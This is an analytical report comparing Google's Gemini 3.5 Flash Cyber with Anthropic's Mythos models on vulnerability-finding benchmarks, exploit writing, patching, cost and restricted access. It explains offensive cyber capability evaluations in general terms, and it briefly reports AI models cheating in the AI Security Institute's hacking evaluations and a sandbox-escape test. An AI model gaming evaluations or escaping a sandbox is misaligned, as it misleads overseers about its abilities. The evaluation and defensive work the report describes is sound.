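The company depthfirst, which tests its own products on CyberGym, found that some of the remaining failures weren't the agent's fault. In some tasks, the description, the patch and the reference answer don't match. In others, the agent finds a real flaw, but not the one that counts as correct. depthfirst therefore thinks the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may mostly reflect how well a company has tuned its system to the benchmark.

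Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5 fit this account. The model crashed the target program in 99.4% of tasks but got credit for only 83.8%, so nearly all its failures involved a crash that didn't pass the check. Some of those crashes may have come from flaws that a defender would want to know about. In their 2025 tests, Wang and colleagues traced crashes like these to previously unknown vulnerabilities and incomplete patches.

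Google DeepMind's results tables for Gemini 4 include four other security benchmarks but not CyberGym. The Berkeley group behind CyberGym has also built a harder successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which contains 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects and requires agents to find each flaw, prove it exists and patch it.

*CyberBench* (2026), from the independent testing company Vals AI, avoids several of the problems with the July comparison. It runs every model in the same simple harness and uses flaws that OSS-Fuzz found after the period CyberGym covers. In half of the test, the agent has to crash a program without a description of the flaw. In the other half, it gets a crashing file and has to write a patch.

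In early November the leading model, Wonder, scored 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon at 77.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Kimi K3 scored 75.2% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.11 per test, compared with $5.11 for Gemini 4 Argon. With only 116 tasks, the standard error is around four points, so the order of these models is uncertain. Restricting access to a model like Flash Cyber does less to hinder attackers if they can download one that is nearly as capable, at least for this kind of work.

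Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, so some low scores understate a model's ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% with its normal safeguards and 74.6% in a version for verified security users. Google's public 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash models all scored around 45%, below the smaller 3.5 Flash-Lite at 59.1%. Stronger safeguards are a more likely reason than weaker ability. Vals AI does not list a score for either version of Flash Cyber.

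## What Google's private tests and its own use show

Google also tested Flash Cyber on private sets of flaws and on Chrome's code. These tests are closer to the work of an engineer checking the next version of Chrome, who has no published answers and none of the descriptions that CyberGym supplies. Google ran ordinary 3.5 Flash on the same tests, so the results can help show what the security training added.

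Google chose the tasks, ran the models and graded the results, and outsiders can't repeat the tests. The tests are still useful because they cover the work Google built the model to do.

### Hard flaws in Chrome and Safari

Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities. *Stronger with every update* (2026), a post by the Chrome security team, describes it as joint work with Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In 2025, Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's graphics code and in V8, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript.

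The Big Sleep team built a test from critical, hard-to-find vulnerabilities in complex programs such as Chrome and Apple's Safari. Popa and Flynn write that the team built it independently, which presumably means the people who trained Flash Cyber didn't choose the vulnerabilities. Flash Cyber clearly beat 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder report that it also beat Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from Anthropic.

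The win over 3.6 Flash is more interesting because that model was newer and much better at coding, scoring 49% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE against 37% for 3.5 Flash. If only general coding skill mattered, 3.6 Flash should have had an advantage over a model built on 3.5 Flash. Security training seems to have helped more than one round of general improvement.

But Google released 3.6 Flash with stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, and safeguards can lower a score on this kind of test. Popa and Flynn write that they tested Flash Cyber "without safety guardrails", but not whether they did the same with 3.6 Flash. If they didn't, part of the gap may come from 3.6 Flash declining to help.

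3.5 Flash Cyber's advantage over Google's general models may not have lasted long either. In a later private test covering 20 programming languages, it scored 46.6%, while the general-purpose 3.7 Flash, released on 13 August, scored 58.9%, according to Zeeb.

Here too, the test may include old Chrome vulnerabilities that Flash Cyber saw in training, because Google trained its models on large projects such as Chromium. Popa and Flynn rule out this problem only for a different test, which used Chrome's commits.

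### Flaws that nobody had announced

The Chrome team runs Big Sleep and CodeMender every 24 hours on all the changes developers submit. Some dangerous changes look harmless because an edit to one file can make safe code in another file vulnerable.

Suppose the photo shop fixes its website by rejecting any caption longer than 64 characters. A year later, another programmer cuts the space for captions from 64 characters to 32 to save memory. The commit changes only that number, so the upload code still accepts captions of up to 64 characters. A caption of 50 characters now passes the length check and overruns the space. A model that reads only the changed line will probably miss this bug. To find it, the model has to compare the new number with the limit in the length check, which is in another file.

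Google tested Flash Cyber on the system that scans Chrome's commits, using vulnerabilities it had not publicly disclosed. Popa and Flynn report a significant improvement over 3.5 Flash. They also say that using undisclosed vulnerabilities kept the test free of contamination for both Gemini and competitors' models.

Because these flaws had no public reports, a model can't have learned about them that way, which is an advantage over CyberGym. This protection is stronger for Anthropic's model than for Google's, because Google both holds the private reports and trains Gemini, so readers have to trust that it kept the reports out of the training data. Chromium is also open source, and the Chrome team warns that a repair can appear in the public code before users receive it. A model could in principle have trained on the repair without seeing any announcement, but this seems a much smaller risk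 than training on a public database of old flaws.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that Popa and Flynn give no false-alarm rate and don't say whether the test included harmless commits. A model that flagged every commit would catch every flaw but be useless. The comparison with 3.5 Flash therefore can't show whether training made Flash Cyber better at telling vulnerable code from safe code or only more likely to flag commits in general.

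The difference affects how much time engineers spend assessing reports. The Chrome team says each report used to take an engineer 5 to 30 minutes, or more. At that rate, 100 false alarms would take about 8 to 50 hours. Google has since automated much of this work with a system that discards spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce each flaw, rates its severity and sends it to the right developer. The team estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month. A cheap model that raises many false alarms is more useful to a company with such a system than to one without it.

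Google labelled the charts for both tests pass@1, but it used the same label for a CyberGym score based on up to five calls to the model. Popa and Flynn don't give the number of calls for these two tests.

### Fifty-five issues in V8

For V8, Google published counts of the distinct, confirmed issues that three models each found with the same number of calls. Flash Cyber found 55, ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47 and Opus 4.6 found 36. Flash Cyber found ten issues that neither of the other models did. The Decoder describes this as another test on commits, but Popa and Flynn describe it only as a test on the V8 engine.

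Google didn't say so, but these numbers also suggest that ordinary Flash found at least two issues that Flash Cyber missed. If ten of Flash Cyber's 55 issues were found by neither of the other two models, ordinary Flash found at most 45 of them, and it found 47 issues in total.

The counts also show that Flash Cyber missed at most 38 of the issues that ordinary Flash and Opus 4.6 found. Those two models made 47 + 36 = 83 finds, and at least 45 of those were of issues that Flash Cyber also found. The three models together therefore found between 57 and 93 distinct issues, and Flash Cyber found between 59% and 96% of them. The low end is unlikely, since it requires that ordinary Flash and Opus 4.6 never found the same issue.

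So a team that ran only the specialised model would have missed at least two issues that a cheap, public model in the same family caught. This fits Simecek and colleagues' finding that a mix of models covers slightly more than repeated passes with one. Chrome's engineers seem to have reached a similar view, because they built their own search agent to work with several models, including open-weight ones, to use the strengths of each.

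Is 55 really better than 47? Suppose the two Gemini models were equally good, so that any issue found by only one of them was equally likely to fall to either. The answer then depends on how much their finds overlapped:

| Found by Flash Cyber but not ordinary Flash | Found by ordinary Flash but not Flash Cyber | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 4% |
| 13 | 5 | about 10% |
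| 18 | 10 | about 18% |

All three rows are consistent with Google's totals. Luck is a poor explanation for the lead in the first row but a fairly good one in the last. The lead over Opus 4.6 is less likely to be luck. Even if the two models had found no issues in common, equally good models would produce a gap as wide as 55 to 36 only about 6% of the time. These figures somewhat understate the role of luck, because a single call can turn up several related issues at once. Google could have settled the question by running the whole test a few more times and publishing the spread of results.

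Counting issues also gives each one equal weight. One model could find 55 minor faults while another finds 36 that include the five most dangerous, and most security teams would prefer the second list. Popa and Flynn don't say how severe the issues were, who confirmed them, or how many an attacker could have used.

The test gave each model the same number of calls, but not necessarily the same budget. If Flash Cyber costs much less per call than Opus 4.6, the test put it at a disadvantage, because the money saved would have bought more calls. If it uses far more tokens per call, its cost advantage shrinks. Galea Curmi and Wilde found ordinary 3.5 Flash surprisingly expensive per confirmed vulnerability, so the saving may not be large.

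The V8 test gives Google's case for repeated calls some support that CyberGym couldn't. A CyberGym task has one right answer, and when the model can't reach it, four more tries often fail in the same way. An engine like V8 has an unknown number of flaws, so a later call can succeed by finding a different one. Popa and Flynn warn that basic models get stuck and report the same issue repeatedly, but they say Flash Cyber keeps finding new ones as the number of calls grows. That is plausible, but a buyer would want to know how quickly new finds become rare, as they began to in IBM's test on Pillow.

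### Why Google compared it with an older Claude

By July 2026 Opus 4.6 was well out of date, as Anthropic had since released Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models. In a note to the chart for the commit test, Popa and Flynn write that Google left out competitors' models released after Opus 4.6 because their built-in safeguards make them refuse the tasks.

In SiliconANGLE's slightly different account, Google said that newer models perform worse at finding vulnerabilities because of their safeguards. "Perform worse" suggests that Google measured the models' performance and got a low score, while "refuse" suggests that there was nothing to measure.

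Both can be true if the models refused only some of the time. Suppose a new model could solve 80% of the tasks but refuses half of them, regardless of difficulty. It would score 40%, while an older model that can solve 50% and never refuses would score 50%, despite being much less capable.

Refusals seem to be patchy. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Project Glasswing* (2026) summarises what the internet company Cloudflare learned from using Mythos. The model refused some security work, but the same task could have a completely different outcome in another context. Cloudflare concluded that these refusals were too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety barrier. They are also a questionable reason to leave a model out of a test, since it might have answered a differently worded request.

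*Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark from the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, offers a partial check. It tests AI agents on several kinds of security task. With both models working in Anthropic's agent Claude Code, Opus 4.6 solved 49.4% of the tasks on vulnerabilities in code, and its successor Opus 4.7 solved 43.8%. On web security tasks, Opus 4.6 solved 41.9% and Opus 4.7 solved 51.6%. So in this set-up the newer model still did plenty of security work, but it was a little worse at the tasks closest to Google's tests. These scores fit "perform worse" better than "refuse", but they can't show whether safeguards caused the drop.

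Vals AI's results for Claude Opus 5.5 are more direct because they compare the model with itself, and its normal safeguards lowered its score by about 19 points. A refusal shows what a customer will get from a product, but very little about what the underlying model could do.

Google removed the safeguards from its own restricted model and compared it with an old public model from Anthropic. That comparison is fair for a company that can only buy Anthropic's public models, since a model that refuses the work doesn't help it. But Flash Cyber is only available to vetted defenders, and some of them could also apply for the less restricted versions that Anthropic and OpenAI offer. A fairer test would have compared Flash Cyber with other restricted models.

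Google may have been able to run Mythos Preview on these tests, because it had access to the model through Project Glasswing. Popa and Flynn don't mention trying it, and the programme's terms may not have allowed Google to publish the result.

The further Opus 4.6 trailed newer models, the more the comparison with it favored Flash Cyber. *Section 3*, a web summary of the hacking chapter in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, describes a test on exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. With the two easiest flaws removed, Opus 4.6 succeeded 7.6% of the time and Mythos Preview 85.2%. The gap may well be smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them, but a model could still beat Opus 4.6 comfortably and remain far behind the best.

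The V8 comparison also included no OpenAI model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence on Mythos, notes that sceptics had said GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. The V8 evidence therefore supports only the claim that Flash Cyber found more than either its base model or an older competitor.

### Two hours in Google's cloud

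Popa and Flynn say that by launch, Flash Cyber was finding and fixing vulnerabilities in the code of Chrome, Android, Google Cloud, YouTube and Google's advertising business. They don't give totals.

Popa and Flynn describe one case in more detail. Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team, which looks for flaws in the company's own cloud services, used the model for two hours and found vulnerabilities that allowed remote code execution in public APIs, the interfaces that outside programs use to send requests to Google's services. It also found a memory flaw in a sensitive live service. The model then wrote an exploit that ran code on the target every time, despite standard protections against such attacks. Popa and Flynn don't say how long the exploit took.

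This is the most impressive result in the July announcement, and the clearest sign of what the model could do for an attacker. A CyberGym task ends when the program crashes, but here the model had to find a flaw that Google's own engineers had missed, without being given a description of it, and use it to take over the software reliably. A very capable security team already looks after that software.

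But this is one case, and Google picked it, so Flash Cyber's success rate could be one session in three or one in three hundred. Professional researchers ran the session, and they presumably chose the targets and may have steered the search. The case shows that Flash Cyber can do this in expert hands, but without a comparison to another model, we can't tell how much the security training helped. Ordinary 3.5 Flash did nearly as well as Flash Cyber on V8, so it might have found some of these flaws too.

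In September Google reported that the same team had used a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to find a critical flaw in under two hours. This is a separate case, but the similar timing makes the two easy to confuse.

### What the testers said

Google's July post also cites early feedback from Wiz and from security engineers under Google Cloud's chief information security officer. Both groups reported a significant improvement over ordinary 3.5 Flash. Their feedback is some evidence because they are practitioners, but both groups belong to Google, and the post includes no figures from them.

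Two outside companies, Salesforce and Robinhood, tested the business version of CodeMender, which runs on Google's public models rather than Flash Cyber. Iain Mulholland, the security chief at Salesforce, said that CodeMender shortens the path from a confirmed vulnerability to a tested fix. Scott Ponte, who runs security operations at Robinhood, said it consistently found critical vulnerabilities that the firm's other AI tools had missed. Their comments are evidence that the harness is useful, and perhaps that it works well without Flash Cyber.

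### Which discoveries belong to this model

Nine days after the launch, the Chrome team reported that Chrome 149 and 150 included fixes for 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. The team's post doesn't name Flash Cyber, so it isn't evidence that the model contributed to those fixes.

| Result | What Google credits |
|---|---|
| 72 fixes contributed to open-source projects by October 2025 | CodeMender, running on Gemini Deep Think models |
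| A flaw that had survived in Chrome for more than 13 years, found in early 2026 | The Chrome team's own agent, running on Gemini |
| More than 20 vulnerabilities blocked before release in May 2026 | Big Sleep and CodeMender, with no model named |
| 1,072 security bugs fixed in Chrome 149 and 150 | AI-written fixes for bugs from many sources |
| 55 issues in V8, and the two-hour case in Google's cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber |

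The dates rule out some of these. CodeMender's 72 fixes came nine months before Google announced Flash Cyber. Google released the base model, 3.5 Flash, on 19 May, so earlier models probably did most of the blocking that month, although Google's own engineers may have had 3.5 Flash before the public did.

The 1,072 figure counts repairs, so it is a poor guide to any one model's skill at finding flaws. Outside researchers also reported many bugs. By March 2026 the Chrome team had received more reports than in all of 2025. The team still relies on fuzzing to find flaws that arise when distant parts of the code interact. Much of the jump in fixes came from AI agents that write several candidate fixes, choose between them and write the tests, which can save developers weeks of work on each repair.

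Google hasn't published enough detail about Flash Cyber's own discoveries to match them to particular flaws. Popa and Flynn give no identifiers for the V8 issues and don't name the cloud services. All their examples come from Google's own code, and they cite no fix accepted by an outside open-source project. Google can repair a cloud service without its customers installing anything, so those flaws may never need a public notice.

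Chrome's security team is more open and says it publicly documents every security bug that reaches the stable version of the browser, whoever found it. If some of the 55 issues were security bugs in a released version of V8, they should eventually appear in Chrome's records. But an entry would have to name Flash Cyber to be public evidence of the model's work, because a credit to Google or Big Sleep could refer to any of several systems.

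## How it compares with Anthropic's Mythos

By July 2026, a great deal had been published about Mythos, some of it by outside testers, but nearly all the public information about Flash Cyber's abilities came from Google. Journalists still compared the two models. Chrome Unboxed, a site that covers Google products, called Flash Cyber the "leaner, faster alternative" to large models such as the "rather expensive Mythos 5".

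Whether the models compete depends on the job. Finding a flaw, proving it with an exploit, patching it and carrying out a whole attack take different skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

### A general model that can hack

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came with the model's general ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, also describes large gains in software engineering, office work and research.

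When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it gave examples from drug design and genomics as well as security. It told customers to expect a model "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview, and its *System Card* (2026) shows Mythos 5 only modestly ahead on security tests. Outside testers mostly tested Mythos Preview, but their results should be a fair guide to Mythos 5, the model on offer when Google announced Flash Cyber.

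### Nobody outside Google tested Flash Cyber in public

No outside organisation seems to have published a test of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. By late November the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had published security evaluations of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but not of Flash Cyber. It evaluated Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Either body may have tested Flash Cyber privately, since governments were among its intended users.

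At the end of August, Wiz's public benchmark included neither Flash Cyber nor Mythos. Ordinary 3.5 Flash, running inside Claude Code, solved 38.1% of the benchmark's tasks on vulnerabilities in code, compared with 49.4% for Opus 4.6. In Google's test on V8, ordinary Flash had beaten Opus 4.6. The tests are very different because Wiz used known flaws in Python, Go and Java. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to treat Google's V8 result as a general ranking, especially since Google owns Wiz.

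| Task | Evidence for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Evidence for Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Google's private tests, including 55 issues in V8 | Anthropic's searches of open-source code, and reports from companies that used the model |
| Proving and exploiting them | CyberGym, and one exploit in Google's cloud | CyberGym, and several tests of exploit writing |
| Patching | Google's statement that the model fixes its own code, without figures | Anthropic's statement that the model is better at patching, without figures |
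| Carrying out a whole attack | None | Simulated attacks run by the AI Security Institute |

CyberGym is the only test on which both models have a published score.

### Finding flaws

Anthropic also uses many model calls to search for bugs, although Google contrasts many cheap calls with a single expensive one. Carlini and colleagues describe how Mythos Preview first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then work through the files, starting with the most promising. Each copy runs in a sealed container with the program and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. A final copy reads each bug report and rejects the trivial ones. In the photo shop's code, the upload file would probably get a 5 because it reads data from strangers, and a file of colour settings would get a 1.

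The researchers ran this procedure about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The best find was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that the other machine has confirmed receiving. A message could crash the system if its starting number was both below a gap and above the highest number confirmed so far. This looks impossible, but the numbers wrap around to zero after about four billion, so a starting number about half that distance away passed both checks.

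Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and was unsure how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at this kind of search. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. A much better model would explain these increases, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding.

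Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than those tools had. AISLE has claimed that small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

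All this helps Google's case, because if older and smaller models were already good at finding flaws, a small model with security training could plausibly come close to Mythos on this task. Flash Cyber beat Opus 4.6 on V8 by about half. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by more in one of Anthropic's tests, causing 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds while Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275. But that was a different test, using around 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, so the two margins don't show whether Flash Cyber or Mythos is better.

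Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Anthropic's contractors checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Without comparable figures for Flash Cyber, a buyer can't tell whether it matches Mythos in the areas where Mythos is probably strongest.

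### From a crash to a working exploit

On most modern computers, the thief's picture file from the photo shop would crash the program without taking it over. One common protection shuffles where things sit in memory, so the thief doesn't know which address to write. Another stops the computer from running instructions in any part of memory that a program can write to, including the space for captions. Popa and Flynn say Flash Cyber's exploit in Google's cloud got past both protections.

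Mythos Preview has done similar things more often and with less help. It wrote an exploit for FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave a stranger on the network complete control of a file server. The exploit strung together 20 fragments of code already on the machine, so it didn't need to run any new instructions. Google's example came from a team of professional vulnerability researchers, whereas Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

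Anthropic also measured how often its models could exploit bugs in Firefox. In this test, the model gets 50 groups of crashes and has five tries with each group to turn a crash into an exploit that copies a secret file. In an earlier version of the experiment, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test leaves out the browser's own sandbox, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, so the exploits aren't 181 separate ways into Firefox. Mythos Preview used four different bugs in total, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

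Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them on writing exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI found that some sceptics who had called the two models equal were partly right, because several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

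Being good at finding vulnerabilities doesn't guarantee being good at exploiting them. Anthropic reports that its later general model, Opus 5, got better at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Flash Cyber could have the same weakness, and a single published exploit isn't enough to rule that out.

### Patching

Defenders care most about patches, but there is almost no evidence of how well either model writes them. Popa and Flynn give no success rate for Flash Cyber's patches. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both exploiting and fixing flaws, but give no figure either.

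The security company Endor Labs tested whether Fable 5 could fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. In Claude Code, the model scored 59.8% for keeping the code working and only 19.0% for security. Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's safeguards, might do much better. The result still shows that a patch can pass a project's ordinary tests and leave the vulnerability open.

CodeMender may give Google an advantage in this task because it reruns the exploit after each patch. A company using Mythos would need to build or buy a harness that does the same.

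### A whole attack

After breaking into a company's network, attackers still have to explore it, steal passwords and move from one computer to the next until they reach their target. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulation of this called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, ending in control of the whole corporate network, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

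Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, in 3 of 10 runs, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 was next with an average of 16. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

Anthropic had expected to lead other companies by 6 to 18 months. But in May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 runs and had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of shorter exercises. Mythos Preview had finished the simulation three times, but one extra success is no evidence of a difference.

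The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Even that gap could be luck, since equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which no other model had done. Together, the results favour Mythos Preview, but ten runs are too few to measure its lead well.

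Attacking these simulations is easier than attacking a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. In July the AI Security Institute also reported finding cheating in all its hacking evaluations, which may have inflated some scores. Other outside testers, whose results appear in Anthropic's system card, found that Mythos Preview couldn't discover a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

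Google has published nothing comparable for Flash Cyber. The closest evidence for any Gemini model in Epoch AI's review comes from CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks from start to finish. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs and Mythos Preview 29.2%, while Google's older flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, completed none. Flash Cyber might do better because it is newer and has security training. Its exploit in Google's cloud doesn't show whether it would, because that exploit covers only the break-in, which the institute's simulations skip.

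Flash Cyber was a plausible competitor to Mythos for a team that wanted to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own code, but there was no evidence that it could test a team's defences by attacking its network.

### How many cheap calls make one expensive call

Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Quartz (2026), and Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Mythos 5. No token price is available for Flash Cyber, so the best substitute is the price of ordinary 3.5 Flash, which Constantin reported as $9 per million output tokens.

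Ignoring input, a call that produces 200,000 output tokens costs $1.80 with ordinary Flash, $10 with Mythos 5 and $25 with Mythos Preview. One Mythos 5 call therefore costs as much as between five and six Flash calls, and one Mythos Preview call costs as much as almost fourteen.

At these prices, a first Flash call finds more per dollar than a Mythos 5 call if its chance of success is more than 18% of Mythos 5's (9 ÷ 50). Against Mythos Preview, the threshold would have been 7%. If Flash writes three times as many tokens to do the same job, the 18% threshold rises to 54%. Later Flash calls usually add less than the first.

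The bill also includes the cost of checking reports. The figure that matters to a buyer is the cost per confirmed flaw:

(cost of the model + cost of checking its reports) ÷ number of confirmed flaws

In the following invented example, both models find ten real flaws in 100 calls, but the cheaper model raises many more false alarms. Checking a report costs $25 if an engineer who earns $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on it. An automatic check, such as running an exploit in a sandbox, might cost $1.

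| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 calls | $180 | $1,000 |
| Reports to check | 100 | 20 |
| Confirmed flaws | 10 | 10 |
| Cost per confirmed flaw, checked by engineers | $268 | $150 |
| Cost per confirmed flaw, checked automatically | $28 | $102 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, the cheaper model, is much more cost-effective than Mythos when software checks the findings, but less so when people have to check them. Google's cost argument therefore depends on how many false alarms CodeMender can remove before a developer sees them, which Google hasn't published.

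Anthropic has published some of the costs of finding vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others. If there were 40 findings, each cost less than $500 on average, before any human checked it. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

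Google gives no cost for the two-hour session in its cloud or for the 55 issues in V8. Galea Curmi and Wilde's cost comparison covered only ordinary 3.5 Flash. Flash Cyber may well have cost less than Mythos for each flaw it found, but nobody has published the numbers that would show it.

### Mythos by November 2026

Anthropic has since upgraded Mythos twice. It says Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its own security tests. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic kept the old base price for Fable 5.1, the public version, but cut the charge for rereading stored input by 75%. That matters for security work because an agent reads the same code many times. Anthropic expected the change to lower the cost of heavily agentic work by up to 45%.

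Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November, with prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than Mythos 5.1, and customers can pay double for a mode up to 2.5 times as fast again. Google had cited speed and price as reasons to choose a small model.

Google has also moved towards larger models. By late November, Google Cloud listed a security version of Gemini 4 Argon among the models that CodeMender supports, alongside Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

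Output from Anthropic's newest Mythos model cost 68% less in November than in April. A Mythos call now costs between four and five times as much as a call of the same length to ordinary 3.5 Flash, down from almost fourteen times.

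## Who could use it, and the case for restricting access

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber but gave outsiders no way to sign up for it. Popa and Flynn promised a limited pilot in which the model would be "exclusively available to governments and trusted partners via CodeMender soon, expanding over time". Writing for business customers the same day, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel called the group "a small set".

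Google offered no public interface, so developers couldn't send the model requests directly or build it into other products. It published no price and didn't define "trusted" or give the pilot's start date, number of places or list of eligible governments. Six days later, *Google Previews Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (McCann, 2026) still described the pilot as upcoming and named no participants. The only testers mentioned in Google's July posts are its own security engineers and Wiz, which Google owns.

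On 2 September Google released a successor model and launched a new access programme, the Fairwind Program. The pilot had been running for at most six weeks by then.

### What everyone else got

Any business customer could try CodeMender in preview with Google's generally available Gemini models. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promised support for other companies' models later in the year. Besides Salesforce and Robinhood, they quoted an engineer at Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, who praised the agent's speed and coverage.

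These customers got the same kind of harness without the security-trained model. On Google's V8 test, the public 3.5 Flash found 85% as many issues as Flash Cyber. Google released 3.7 Flash within weeks, which may have closed the gap. But customers may not have got all of that ability, because Google's public Flash models seem to refuse much security work.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing began in April with eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get access. Anthropic estimated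 that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

OpenAI let people apply, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, vetted defenders got a version that refused less security work, and a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI checked applicants' identities and required phishing-resistant logins.

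OpenAI compared versions of GPT-5.5 using a flaw that was already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it, while the version for vetted defenders wrote one. OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live website. The defenders' version refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and ran it successfully on a test server.

Both companies later widened access. In August, Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to business customers through Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and returns findings and suggested fixes (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers can't prompt the model directly. Anthropic argued that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model, and that providing only a patch or an alert is much safer.

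The same reasoning could explain why Google planned to offer Flash Cyber only through CodeMender. But CodeMender also writes exploits and runs them on the customer's machines. Participants would therefore get exploits as well as patches, so Google would have to be more careful about whom it admitted.

In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three access tiers that security teams could apply for. By late November, OpenAI had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but Red is only for approved organisations. OpenAI's reviewers consider an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve security for others. Paying doesn't guarantee a place, and members may not resell their access. GPT-5.5-Cyber is now closed to new users, and OpenAI will remove it from its developer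 interface on 1 February 2027.

### The head-start argument

Popa and Flynn justify the restriction by saying that it gives defenders "a head start". Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, calls the same thing an "adaptation window". Anthropic makes the case at more length, and it runs roughly like this:

1. A company builds a model that finds flaws more cheaply than anything attackers have.
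2. It gives the model to selected defenders and keeps it from everyone else.
3. The defenders find flaws and patch them, and users install the patches.
4. Months later, attackers get a model that is about as good.
5. They search the same software, but many of the flaws they could have used are gone.

The third step is the hard one. Suppose attackers' future model would find 100 usable flaws in some set of programs. The share that defenders close in time is

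share found first × share of those patched × share of those patches installed

If defenders find 80 of 100 flaws, developers patch 60% of those and users install 75% of the patches, only 36 flaws are fixed (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.36), and attackers can still use the other 64. Finding all 100 would still leave them 55, so a better model for finding flaws helps little when patching is slow.

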